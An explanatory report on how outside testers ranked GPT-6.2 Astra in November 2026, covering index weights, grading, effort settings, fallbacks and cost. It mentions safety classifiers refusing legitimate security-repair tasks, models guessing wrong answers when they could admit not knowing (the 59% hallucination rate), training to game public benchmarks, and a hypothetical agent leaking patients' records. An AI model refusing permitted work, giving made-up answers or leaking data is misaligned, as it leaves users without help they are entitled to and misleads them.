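# Independent benchmark rankings of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026

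## GPT-6.2 Astra, its testers and how model benchmarks work

GPT-6.2 Astra is a large language model that OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. By November 26, two outside testers had ranked Astra against its rivals. Artificial Analysis put it second and SemiAnalysis put it first. The news site Implicator reported that a compiler project using Astra had failed.

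According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is for the hardest projects and Sol is for everyday work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both models became available on the same day in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex and through the API, which lets other companies' software use the models.

API customers pay by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $40 per million output tokens, which it writes, including its reasoning. Both prices are 20% below the $10 and $50 of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was released on September 3 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The price of cached input, meaning text the model has already processed earlier in the same job, fell more steeply, from $1.00 to $0.40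 per million tokens. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists Sol's prices per million tokens as $2 for input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output.

Astra's main rivals come from Anthropic and Google. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the same input and output prices as Astra. Its Claude Opus 5.5 led both Artificial Analysis's current index and SemiAnalysis's benchmark when each launched. Google's rivals to Astra are Gemini 4 Carbon, which was not yet generally available at the start of November, and Gemini 4 Neon, which came out a day after Astra.

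### The testers and their interests

OpenAI published its own scores at the release. It reported that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. A developer chooses which of its results to advertise, so buyers also look for independent tests. Here, "independent" means only that the developer did not run the test. The tester may still do business with developers, or with the companies that supply the test questions.

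Artificial Analysis is a San Francisco company that tests AI models and the cloud services and chips that run them. It aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release. Its page *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists data subscriptions at $417 a month per seat for small organisations, and advice and custom benchmarking for larger customers. The company invites model developers to ask about private benchmarking and launch support, so a company in the ranking may also be a customer. Its stated policy is that providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a place on the website.

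Some of Artificial Analysis's tests are joint projects. On November 10 it launched a knowledge-work benchmark with Google DeepMind, and its partners on a cyber defence index include IBM and Nvidia, which both make models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The backers it lists include Adam D'Angelo, who has sat on OpenAI's board, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both joined Meta in 2025. Calling the company "independent" therefore does not mean that it has no ties to the firms it ranks, though none of these ties is evidence that anyone manipulated a score.

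SemiAnalysis is a research firm best known for its coverage of the chip industry. It sells newsletter subscriptions and market research, and both of its articles on GDPx, its benchmark for AI agents, are paid posts. It tested hardware before it tested models. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced its open-source benchmark of how well AI chips handle long coding sessions.

SemiAnalysis worked with 14 data companies on GDPx and lists them by field on its *GDPx* site. LatchBio, for example, is the partner for biology and Datacurve the one for software engineering. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) credits much of the recent improvement in specialist benchmarks to start-ups that build reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which developers train models. Because developers are the natural buyers of these environments, a GDPx partner may sell to companies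 whose models its tasks help to rank. A task that the best models fail is also good advertising for the company that wrote it.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute. It publishes data on subjects including chip sales and public opinion, as well as work on methods, such as Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. OpenAI paid for the original problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark.

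Implicator, a news outlet, reported other people's tests of Astra but ran none itself, so its articles are not separate measurements.

### How an agent benchmark works

An agent benchmark measures whether a model can carry out a job from start to finish. Suppose a tester wants to compare two models, A and B, on office work. The tester writes three tasks: match a folder of invoices to a bank statement, summarise a contract, and repair a security flaw in a small program. Each task has five checks. One check on the first task might be that the finished spreadsheet lists the two unpaid invoices.

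A language model on its own only produces text, so testers run it inside a harness. This software gives the model tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. It also sets limits and manages the model's context, which is the material the model receives at each step. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, Artificial Analysis allows an agent 500 turns per task and no internet access. In AutomationBench-AA, where agents operate simulated business apps, the limit is 50 turns. A model that works well but needs many turns might do better under the 500-turn limit.

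The tester also picks an effort level, which sets how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's settings include high, xhigh and max, and the choice can change the cost several-fold. When Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra to draw a pelican on a bicycle, he paid 11.55 cents at high, 17.70 at xhigh and 88.71 at max. The older GPT-6 Astra cost more at high (18.37 cents) but less at max (63.21 cents), even though its price per token was higher. At list prices, the max drawings work out to roughly 22,000 output tokens for the new model and 12,600 for the old one. One drawing per setting is too few to establish a general rule, but the max results show how a model with a lower price per token can cost more by using more tokens.

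Models seldom produce the same work twice, so testers often repeat each task and average the results. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and five at each question in a small set of hard physics problems. It runs AA-Briefcase only once per task. In the invented test, each model gets two attempts at everything:

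| Task | Model A: checks passed out of 5 | Model B: checks passed out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the invoices | 5 and 5 | 5 and 4 |
| Summarise the contract | 2 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Repair the security flaw | blocked twice | 3 and 4 |
| Score with binary grading | 33% | 17% |
| Score with partial grading | 43% | 80% |

Binary grading gives credit only to an attempt that passes every check. Model A has two perfect attempts out of six and Model B has one, so A scores higher. Partial grading also gives credit for the correct parts of imperfect attempts, which puts B well ahead.

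Each method can be justified. A nearly correct spreadsheet may save an accountant little time if they have to search it for the one mistake, which favours binary marks. But on very hard tasks, binary marks can leave every model tied at the bottom. Kan, Megalaa and Patel reported that nearly every model scored exactly zero on the finance and legal tasks of GDPx at its launch. Artificial Analysis uses both methods and some mixtures. In AutomationBench-AA, a model's score for a task is the share of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke something it should have left alone.

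Testers use programs to score results that are easy to check, such as whether repaired code passes its tests. For reports and slides, they often use other AI models as judges. Artificial Analysis uses Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models as judges for AA-Briefcase, to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family.

A safety classifier, a filter that blocks requests judged dangerous, caused Model A's two zeros on the security task. It stopped the model before it could start, since a request to repair a flaw can look much like a request to exploit one. If the tester drops that task, A's binary score rises to 50% and B's to 25%. SemiAnalysis faced this choice with real models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers lowered the overall scores of Astra and Fable 5.2, and it includes a second leaderboard without cybersecurity,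 biology and alignment. SemiAnalysis thought either version was defensible, because a refusal is a real limit for the user but a poor measure of a model's intelligence.

Some developers reduce the problem with a fallback, which sends a blocked request to another, usually weaker, model. If a fallback solved the security task once, A's binary score would rise from 33% to 50%, and a third of its successes would have come from a different model. Testers treat these cases differently. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 with the older Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback, and labelled the result to show this. The Agents' Last Exam results for Fable 5.2 leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model, as OpenAI noted when it compared Astra with them.

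Cost per task is the average price of all the tokens a model uses to finish one task in the test. If model A, at Astra's prices, read 200,000 new input tokens and 1 million cached ones over its six attempts and wrote 300,000 output tokens, those tokens would cost $1.60, $0.40 and $12.00 respectively. The total would be $14.00, or $2.33 per attempt. Without the cache discount, the same run would cost $3.60 per attempt. The discount makes more difference for agents than for a single chatbot question, because agents repeatedly reread their earlier steps. Artificial Analysis divides the total cost of running its index by the number of tasks, and it estimates the cached share from live measurements of each model.

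Testers often plot cost against score and mark the Pareto frontier, which consists of the models whose scores no cheaper model matches or beats. A model's place on the frontier depends on the grading as well as the price. If B costs $1.00 per attempt, both models are on the frontier with binary grading, because A scores higher and B is cheaper. With partial grading, B also scores higher, so A drops off.

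All of these figures are less informative if a model has seen the test beforehand. Developers train models on internet text that can include public test questions and answers, and they can also train them on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark. Lambert (2026) argued in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the industry knows much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks. Testers usually guard against this by keeping some questions or answers private. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private test sets in September, saying it wanted to prevent gaming. However, outsiders cannot check unpublished questions for mistakes. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Briefcase, which lets readers judge the style of the tasks but not the quality of each one.

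### The sequence of releases and rankings

The tests and the models changed almost together in the autumn of 2026:

- October 27: Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, with 60% of the weight on private test sets or unpublished answers. Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57.
- November 1 to 2: SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, with 206 tasks in 11 fields. Opus 5.5 led with 12.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%.
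- November 9: Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.
- November 17: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Artificial Analysis published its ranking the same day, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).
- November 18: Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis covered in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.
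- November 26: SemiAnalysis updated the GDPx leaderboard.

Neon was therefore not among the models ranked when Astra placed second on November 17. The GDPx update nine days later included Neon and new models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot.

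## How Artificial Analysis ranked the model second

On November 17, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index with 62 points, behind Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. Each model ran at its highest effort setting. The order of the top models is somewhat uncertain, because Fable's lead over Astra disappears when Fable runs at its xhigh setting instead of max, and Gemini 4 Neon came within a point of Astra a day later.

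### How the index combines nine tests

The index is a weighted average of a model's scores on nine tests:

Index = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w₉ × s₉

Each s is a test score between 0 and 100, and each w is the weight of that test. The weights add up to 100%. A 20-point gap between two models on a test weighted 15% adds 3 points (0.15 × 20) to the difference between their index scores, which equals the total difference between Fable and Astra. The same gap on a test weighted 5% adds 1 point.

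Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* divides the tests into four groups that count for 25% each:

| Group | Test | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | 1 | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Yes |
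| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 3 | No |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | No |

The four groups have equal weight, so the index is the average of their scores. The machine-learning researcher Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. These average 26.05, and the model's official index score is 26.0.

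A test's weight in the index depends little on how many tasks it has. Solving one more CritPt physics problem in all five attempts adds 2.5 points to the CritPt score and 0.25 points to the index. One more correct answer in AA-Omniscience adds about 0.003 points to the index through the accuracy score, so one CritPt problem counts roughly as much as 75 factual questions.

The five private tests make up 60% of the index. The other 40% comes from public tests, including Terminal-Bench-Science, where Astra came first.

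### What a model has to do in each test

AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that would take people several weeks. The model receives thousands of source files and produces documents as it works through a series of linked tasks. All 91 tasks come from just four projects. Artificial Analysis grades the work on correctness, quality of analysis and presentation, partly with rubrics (lists of specific requirements) and partly by comparing two models' work side by side.

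The comparisons produce an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest AA-Briefcase rating in October, at 1812. Raschka explains that Elo ratings can shift as new competitors arrive, so Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in a model's official total. The rating on the website can still change, so an average of the published group scores may differ slightly from the total.

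In AutomationBench-AA, the model works through the interfaces that programs use. The work resembles office tasks such as moving customer details from one application to another. The score counts completed objectives. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led in October with 78%.

GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI, covers long professional documents totaling 4,592 pages. The model has no tools and must answer from the document. An AI judge checks the answer against a rubric, and the model gets credit only if the answer meets every requirement. The best score in October was 33%.

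The two coding tests have different standards for success. FrontierCode 2.0 comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and its tasks are changes to real open-source projects. Automatic tests and an AI judge assess whether the project's maintainer would accept each change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of command-line tasks with automatic tests, and code that passes them gets full credit even if a maintainer would reject it.

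Terminal-Bench-Science uses the same method for scientific research. Experts select and review the tasks, which span five fields. A task counts only if the model passes every test. CritPt has 70 research-level physics problems whose answers are numbers, formulas or short programs. Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of them in the index because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. The models can run Python code but have no internet access.

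HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Half of its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 78% on the reasoning half, but Opus scored 58% on the knowledge half and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. AA-Omniscience also tests factual knowledge without tools. Its accuracy score makes up 10% of the index, and its score for not making up answers makes up 5%.

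The model can use tools in six of the nine tests, which carry 70% of the weight. Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode and CritPt in Stirrup, its own harness. Using one harness for every model makes the comparison fairer, but customers often use a model in its developer's own software, such as OpenAI's Codex. Artificial Analysis measures those combinations in its Coding Agent Index, which does not count towards the Intelligence Index. Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on the Coding Agent Index.

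The index is also mostly in English and mostly text. Artificial Analysis tests images, speech and other languages separately. It acknowledges that the index may not apply to every use, but calls the index the most useful overall comparison of language models.

### Where Astra gained and where Fable was ahead

The five highest-placed models on November 17, each at its top effort setting, were:

1. Claude Fable 5.2: 65
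2. GPT-6.2 Astra: 62
3. Gemini 4 Carbon: 60
4. Claude Opus 5.5: 59
5. GPT-6.2 Sol: 57, level with the older GPT-6 Astra

Fable's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and the others from the Artificial Analysis announcement of the OpenAI models.

Astra did well on the science tests, leading Terminal-Bench-Science and coming second to Fable on CritPt. It also came second to Fable on HLE-Diamond and on the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience. Fable was therefore ahead on tests with 30% of the weight, and Astra on one with 15%. The announcement's text does not give the two models' scores on these tests or compare them on the remaining 55%.

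Given the weights, Fable would have needed an average lead of at least 10 points on CritPt, HLE-Diamond and factual accuracy to finish 3 points ahead if the two models had tied on everything else. It would have needed an even larger lead to make up for Astra's higher score on Terminal-Bench-Science. Leading models do sometimes differ by that much, but Fable probably outscored Astra on some other benchmarks too.

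GDP.pdf is unlikely to be the main source of the gap. The best models score only about a third of the available marks there, so even a model with no correct answers would lose less than 2 index points to the leader. AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0 together have 40% of the weight and could contribute more. On AA-Briefcase, though, Opus 5.5 still had a higher Elo rating than Fable, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) noted from Anthropic's results in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

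The October results, when Opus 5.5 finished one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra, give a more exact picture of how leads cancel out. Artificial Analysis published both models' scores on four of the tests:

| Test | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on Opus's lead, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 42% | +0.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 63% | −0.6 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 61% | 72% | −1.1 |
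| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 64% | +0.4 |

On these tests alone, Opus would have been 0.7 points behind, so it must have gained about 1.7 points on the other five to finish a point ahead. This calculation is approximate because the CritPt figure for GPT-6 Astra is from its high setting. A customer who mainly wanted help with physics would have had good reason to choose the second-place model.

Astra's 5-point improvement over GPT-6 Astra probably came from several areas as well. Science scores would have had to rise by an average of 20 points to account for all of it. Astra's wins in separate tests of 3D design and robotics did not affect its score because neither test is in the index.

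A change in the index does not explain the improvement. Artificial Analysis had moved from version 5.0 to 5.0.1 by the time it published Fable 5.2's page, but both versions have the same nine tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at the October launch and still has 57 on Artificial Analysis' page *GPT-6 Astra*, which already lists GPT-6.2 Astra as the model's replacement. Opus 5.5 rose from 58 to 59, but either the version change or a small correction that crossed a rounding boundary, for example from 58.4 to 58.6, could have caused that.

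### What the 59% hallucination rate means

Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 59% for Astra and 55% for Sol at max effort. These figures do not mean that more than half of the models' answers were false. The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and it is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have said that it did not know:

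Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions not answered)

Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 295 wrongly and declines 205. Its hallucination rate is 295 out of 500, or 59%, although it answered only 29.5% of all the questions wrongly. A model with 800 correct answers and 118 wrong ones on the same questions would have the same rate. Working out how often a user will see a false answer therefore requires the accuracy as well.

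Artificial Analysis subtracts the rate from 100% and gives the result a weight of 5%. Astra therefore earned about 2 index points here (0.05 × 41). With the same accuracy but no wrong guesses, it would have earned 5 points, and its total would have roughly matched Fable's.

Guessing more can lower a model's score on the index, even though lucky guesses raise its accuracy and accuracy has twice the weight of the hallucination rate. In the example above, if the model guessed on 100 of the questions it had declined and got half of them right, its accuracy would rise from 50% to 55%, which would add 0.5 index points. Its hallucination rate would rise from 59% to 77%, which would subtract about 0.9. For this model, a guess raises the score only when it has a better than 70% chance of being right.

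Astra's rate is high even for a leading model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a rate of 50% for Opus 5, an earlier model, and questioned its reliability where mistakes have serious consequences. The article attributed the rate to Opus 5's tendency to answer even when unsure. Artificial Analysis has since revised the questions, so the 9-point difference is approximate. The test also gives models no tools, and an agent that can look up a fact may have less need to guess.

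### Effort levels and the tie at 62

The choice of effort level can matter more than the choice of model. Artificial Analysis lists the following results for GPT-6 Astra:

| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million |
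| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million |

Raising the effort setting from xhigh to max doubled the time per task and added 2 points. Medium is the default for this model, so customers who didn't change the setting got a model that scored 52, not 57. The differences are larger for Opus 5.5, which scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max, for ten times the cost. Only 8 points separate first and fifth place in the November ranking.

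More effort does not improve scores on every test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh, though its overall index score was a point higher at xhigh.

Fable 5.2 scores 3 points lower at xhigh than at max. Ten days after Astra's release, Mowshowitz pointed out in his review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), that the lower score puts Fable level with Astra at 62. He considered xhigh the more reasonable setting for Fable.

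This tie compares Fable at xhigh with Astra at max. That doesn't necessarily put Fable at a disadvantage, because each developer names the effort levels for its own models, and Anthropic's xhigh may not match OpenAI's xhigh in time, tokens or money. A customer with a fixed budget would do better to compare the two models at settings that cost about the same.

Neither maximum setting is typical of everyday use. According to Mowshowitz's earlier review of Fable, Anthropic advises using Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most work and Fable for the hardest technical projects. Anthropic also suggests that customers considering max should probably switch to a larger model first. Fable users have no larger model to switch to except Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards on cybersecurity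 and biology.

### Answers from fallback models

When those safeguards block a request, another Claude model can answer it, and Artificial Analysis counts that answer towards Fable's score. It therefore labels the 65-point score "Default Fallback". The score measures the service that a customer would get from Anthropic with the fallback on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI about the earlier Fable 5, describes the alternative of leaving the fallback off and counting each refusal as a failure.

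Fallback models handled a small share of the work for Fable 5.2's predecessors. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks for Fable 5, mostly science questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens for Fable 5.1. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of tokens.

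Another testing company, Vals AI, recalculated Claude Fable 5.1's scores without the help of fallback models. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on an older version of Terminal-Bench, where fallback models assisted with 23 of the 267 attempts. Counting all 23 as failures lowered the score to 79.03%. That drop equals 16 attempts, so about two-thirds of the assisted attempts had succeeded. The same change lowered Fable 5.1's score on Vals AI's overall index by less than 2 points.

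A loss of 2 points would leave Fable 5.2 at 63 on the Intelligence Index, still just ahead of Astra. This is only a rough guide because the model and the tests are different. At xhigh, where the two models are level, even a small loss would put Fable behind.

### How much a gap of one or three points means

The announcement of Astra's second place does not state a margin of error. It is possible to make a rough estimate from the number of tasks in each test. Suppose Artificial Analysis replaced its 70 scientific tasks with 70 new ones of similar difficulty. A model that had scored 63% might do better or worse simply because the new tasks suited it more or less well. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such a change, is:

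√(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.058, or about 6 percentage points

At a weight of 15%, this is worth 0.9 index points. Doing the same calculation for the other percentage-based tests, with October's leading scores, and combining the results gives about 1.5 index points for a single model. AA-Briefcase would increase that figure because its 91 tasks come from only four projects.

The true figure is smaller because several attempts at each task average out some of the luck, and because all the models face the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers everyone's score. If two models share about half of the luck, the standard error of the gap between them is also about 1.5 points. Fable's 3-point lead at max would then be twice the standard error, which is reasonably good evidence of a real difference on this kind of work. Astra's 2-point lead over Carbon would be weaker evidence.

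Astra's one-point lead over Gemini 4 Neon is even weaker. Neon placed third on November 18 with 61 points at xhigh. Because Artificial Analysis rounds these scores to whole numbers, the actual difference could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points, so the lead is not a good reason to choose Astra over Neon.

The choice of tests can change the ranking much more than luck on individual tasks. On September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 equal first, with 53 points each at max effort. On version 5 of the index, with no new release of either model, GPT-6 Astra has 57 points, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at 50.

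Between those two rankings, Artificial Analysis removed three tests, added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, and replaced or revised others. GPT-6 Astra was the best model on Terminal-Bench-Science in October and joint second on FrontierCode. The new selection may well be better, since Artificial Analysis wanted harder and more realistic tasks with more private questions. But equally reasonable selections can evidently produce results that differ by more than twice the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

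### Cost per task

Fable 5.2 was the most expensive of the 73 models on its Artificial Analysis comparison page. It cost an average of $26.54 per task at max effort and took 44 minutes. Neon cost $6.44, took about 21 minutes and scored 4 points lower.

These costs are weighted averages. Artificial Analysis calculates the average cost per task in each test, including the tokens that the model reads, stores, rereads and writes, then combines the nine averages using the same weights as the index. Without the weights, the 3,000 short questions in AA-Omniscience would make up more than half of the tasks and sharply lower the average. Long jobs still cost much more than the average. If the three tests without tools cost almost nothing per question, Fable's average for the other six would be about $38 per task.

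Astra and Fable have the same list prices, so a difference in cost per task must come mainly from how many tokens each model uses. Fable generated 275 million output tokens during the index, which would cost $11,000 at list price. Astra generated about a fifth as many. Fable also processed 28.3 billion input tokens, but most of these would have been repeats of earlier text, which Anthropic discounts by 98%. At that discount, Fable's cached text costs $0.16 per million tokens, less than half of Astra's $0.40.

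The text of the announcement does not state a cost per task for GPT-6.2 Astra, but its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, cost $6.24 per task at max effort. If the new model used the same number of tokens, its lower prices would bring the cost below $5, less than a fifth of Fable's. It may use more tokens, as it did in Willison's single drawing at max effort, but it would have to use more than five times as many as its predecessor to cost as much as Fable.

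The Pareto frontier of score against cost per task supports the same conclusion. On November 17, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models occupied most of the frontier, and Anthropic's and Meta's occupied the rest. Google had no model on it, although Carbon scored 60 at a standard cost of $7.76 per task. Only Astra and Fable scored higher, so some setting of one of them must have at least matched Carbon's score without costing more. Mowshowitz also placed Astra on the frontier.

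Fable's own place on the frontier is weaker evidence of good value. The model with the highest score is always on the frontier because no cheaper model can match its score, so Fable would have been there even at $100 per task.

Artificial Analysis also draws a second frontier using output tokens instead of dollars. OpenAI's models reached most scores with fewer output tokens than other companies' models, and Fable was the only model on this frontier from outside OpenAI. The comparison removes the effect of prices, which a company can cut overnight, but it also leaves out input tokens, which make up most of what an agent processes.

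Fable 5.2 cost more per task than Fable 5.1, even though Anthropic had cut its prices per token. Fable 5.1 was priced at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 25% more than Fable 5.2. Its cost per task was $13.04 in the October article and $10.85 on its Artificial Analysis page. Fable 5.2 wrote two and a half times as many tokens and scored 15 points higher. Google's Neon cost 17% less per task than Carbon because its prices per token were 25% lower, though it used about 15% more output tokens per task.

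For many customers, Sol may be the more important of OpenAI's two releases. It matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost, or roughly $0.94 per task. Fable at max scored 8 points more than Sol but cost about 28 times as much. Whether Fable is worth the extra money depends on how expensive a failed task would be. Its price of about $26 per task is small compared with a day of an engineer's time spent repairing a mistake, but it adds up quickly for a company that processes thousands of routine documents.

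## How SemiAnalysis's GDPx ranked the model first

On November 26, SemiAnalysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4% and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, with 10.9%. Most of Astra's lead over Fable probably comes from alignment, one of the benchmark's 11 domains, where Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 9.3%. The two models were about level on average across the other ten domains.

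### How SemiAnalysis built the benchmark

GDPx has 206 tasks, or about 19 per domain. On the GDPx site, Kan and colleagues list the data companies that supplied each domain. The right-hand column gives the best model in each domain at the launch, as Kan and colleagues described the results:

| Domain | Data partners | Best model at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex | Claude Opus 5.5 |
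| Hardware design | Beautiful Machines | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Quant trading | Third Moment | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Recursive self-improvement | Extrapolate | GPT-6 Astra |
| Materials science | ValenceForge, Emulated | GPT-6 Astra |
| Biology | LatchBio | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Software engineering | Datacurve | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Cybersecurity | Arithmetic | Muse Wonder Full (Meta) |
| Alignment | Fleet | No model above 9.3% |
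| Finance | Living Context | Nearly all at zero |
| Legal | Chakra | Nearly all at zero |

Quant trading is trading based on mathematical models of the market. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. Alignment is about whether an agent behaves as people would want it to.

Nine of the 11 domains get their tasks from a single company. If that company writes unclear instructions or marks too strictly, no other supplier's tasks in the domain can offset the mistake.

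GDPx's tasks are very hard. Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12.0%, whereas the best model often scores over 50% on a new benchmark, as Kan and colleagues pointed out in their November 26 update. They described Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, as saturated, meaning the top models score too well for the test to separate them. GDPx leaves later models far more room to improve.

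A model might score poorly on a legal task because it takes a lawyer's judgement, or because the instructions leave out something the grader expects, so a low score does not prove that the task is good. Kan and colleagues argue that it takes expertise to write a finance or cybersecurity task that models solve less than 20% of the time and that is hard for the right reasons. They say many popular benchmarks contain unfair tasks, and they worked with specialist companies to avoid including such tasks in their own.

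On tests this hard, a small improvement in a model can produce a large jump in its score. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps will finish about 12% of such tasks (0.9²⁰). At 92%, it will finish about 19%. These two rates happen to be close to the best GDPx scores at the start and end of November. Real tasks are less regular, but the example shows why a model with twice the score need not be twice as capable.

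Choosing tasks that current models fail can also favour later models. If the partners tested their tasks on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and kept the ones those models did worst on, the launch scores would understate what the two models can do in these fields. A later model with different weaknesses would then do better by comparison, even if it were no better overall. This would affect GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over the launch models more than its lead over Fable 5.2, which also came out after the launch.

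### Why GDPx leaves out most of the economy

SemiAnalysis chose domains where it expects the most advanced models to be worth the most money, and excluded government, real estate and insurance. Kan and colleagues predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from fields where the best models bring a high return, rather than from across the whole economy.

Kan and colleagues argue that a company will pay for an expensive model only if its extra ability is worth more than the extra cost. They say Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worthwhile for many tasks, and they expect that to be true of more tasks as models become more powerful. A test of routine office work would therefore reveal little about the value of the best models, because a cheaper model could do the same work.

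The main alternative is to choose work by its share of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses this approach. According to Epoch AI, GDPval covers nine sectors that together make up the largest share of US GDP, including government, healthcare and manufacturing. In each sector, OpenAI chose the highest-earning occupations in which most of the work is digital. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations.

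Unlike GDPx scores, GDPval scores include a comparison with people. An expert ranks a model's work against a human professional's without knowing which is which. A buyer cannot tell from a GDPx score of 19.3% alone whether a human specialist would have scored 30% or 90%.

Kan and colleagues also object to GDPval's age and consider its tasks inadequate for today's best models. OpenAI designed it when agents were hardly in use, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still report GDPval results when they release new models. SemiAnalysis criticises the choice of fields in Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI used to advertise Astra's advantage over Fable.

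SemiAnalysis is right that a sector's share of GDP is a poor guide to where a better model would matter. A large sector may consist mostly of work that AI cannot do, or that a cheap model already does well. But SemiAnalysis's alternative depends on a revenue forecast that could be wrong. Falling prices would make advanced models worthwhile for more kinds of work, and Astra costs 20% less per token than its predecessor.

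The forecast also doesn't specify how much each field should count. If SemiAnalysis gives all 11 domains equal weight, materials science counts as much as software engineering, although the two are unlikely to bring in the same revenue. Applying the argument strictly would mean giving more weight to fields with higher expected revenue. But that would require an estimate for each field, which people could reasonably dispute, so equal weights are simpler.

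Alignment is also an odd member of the list, because chip design and law are fields of work, while alignment is mostly about how an agent behaves in any field. Good behaviour has economic value, since few hospitals would use an agent that leaks patients' records, but a customer could reasonably want it scored separately.

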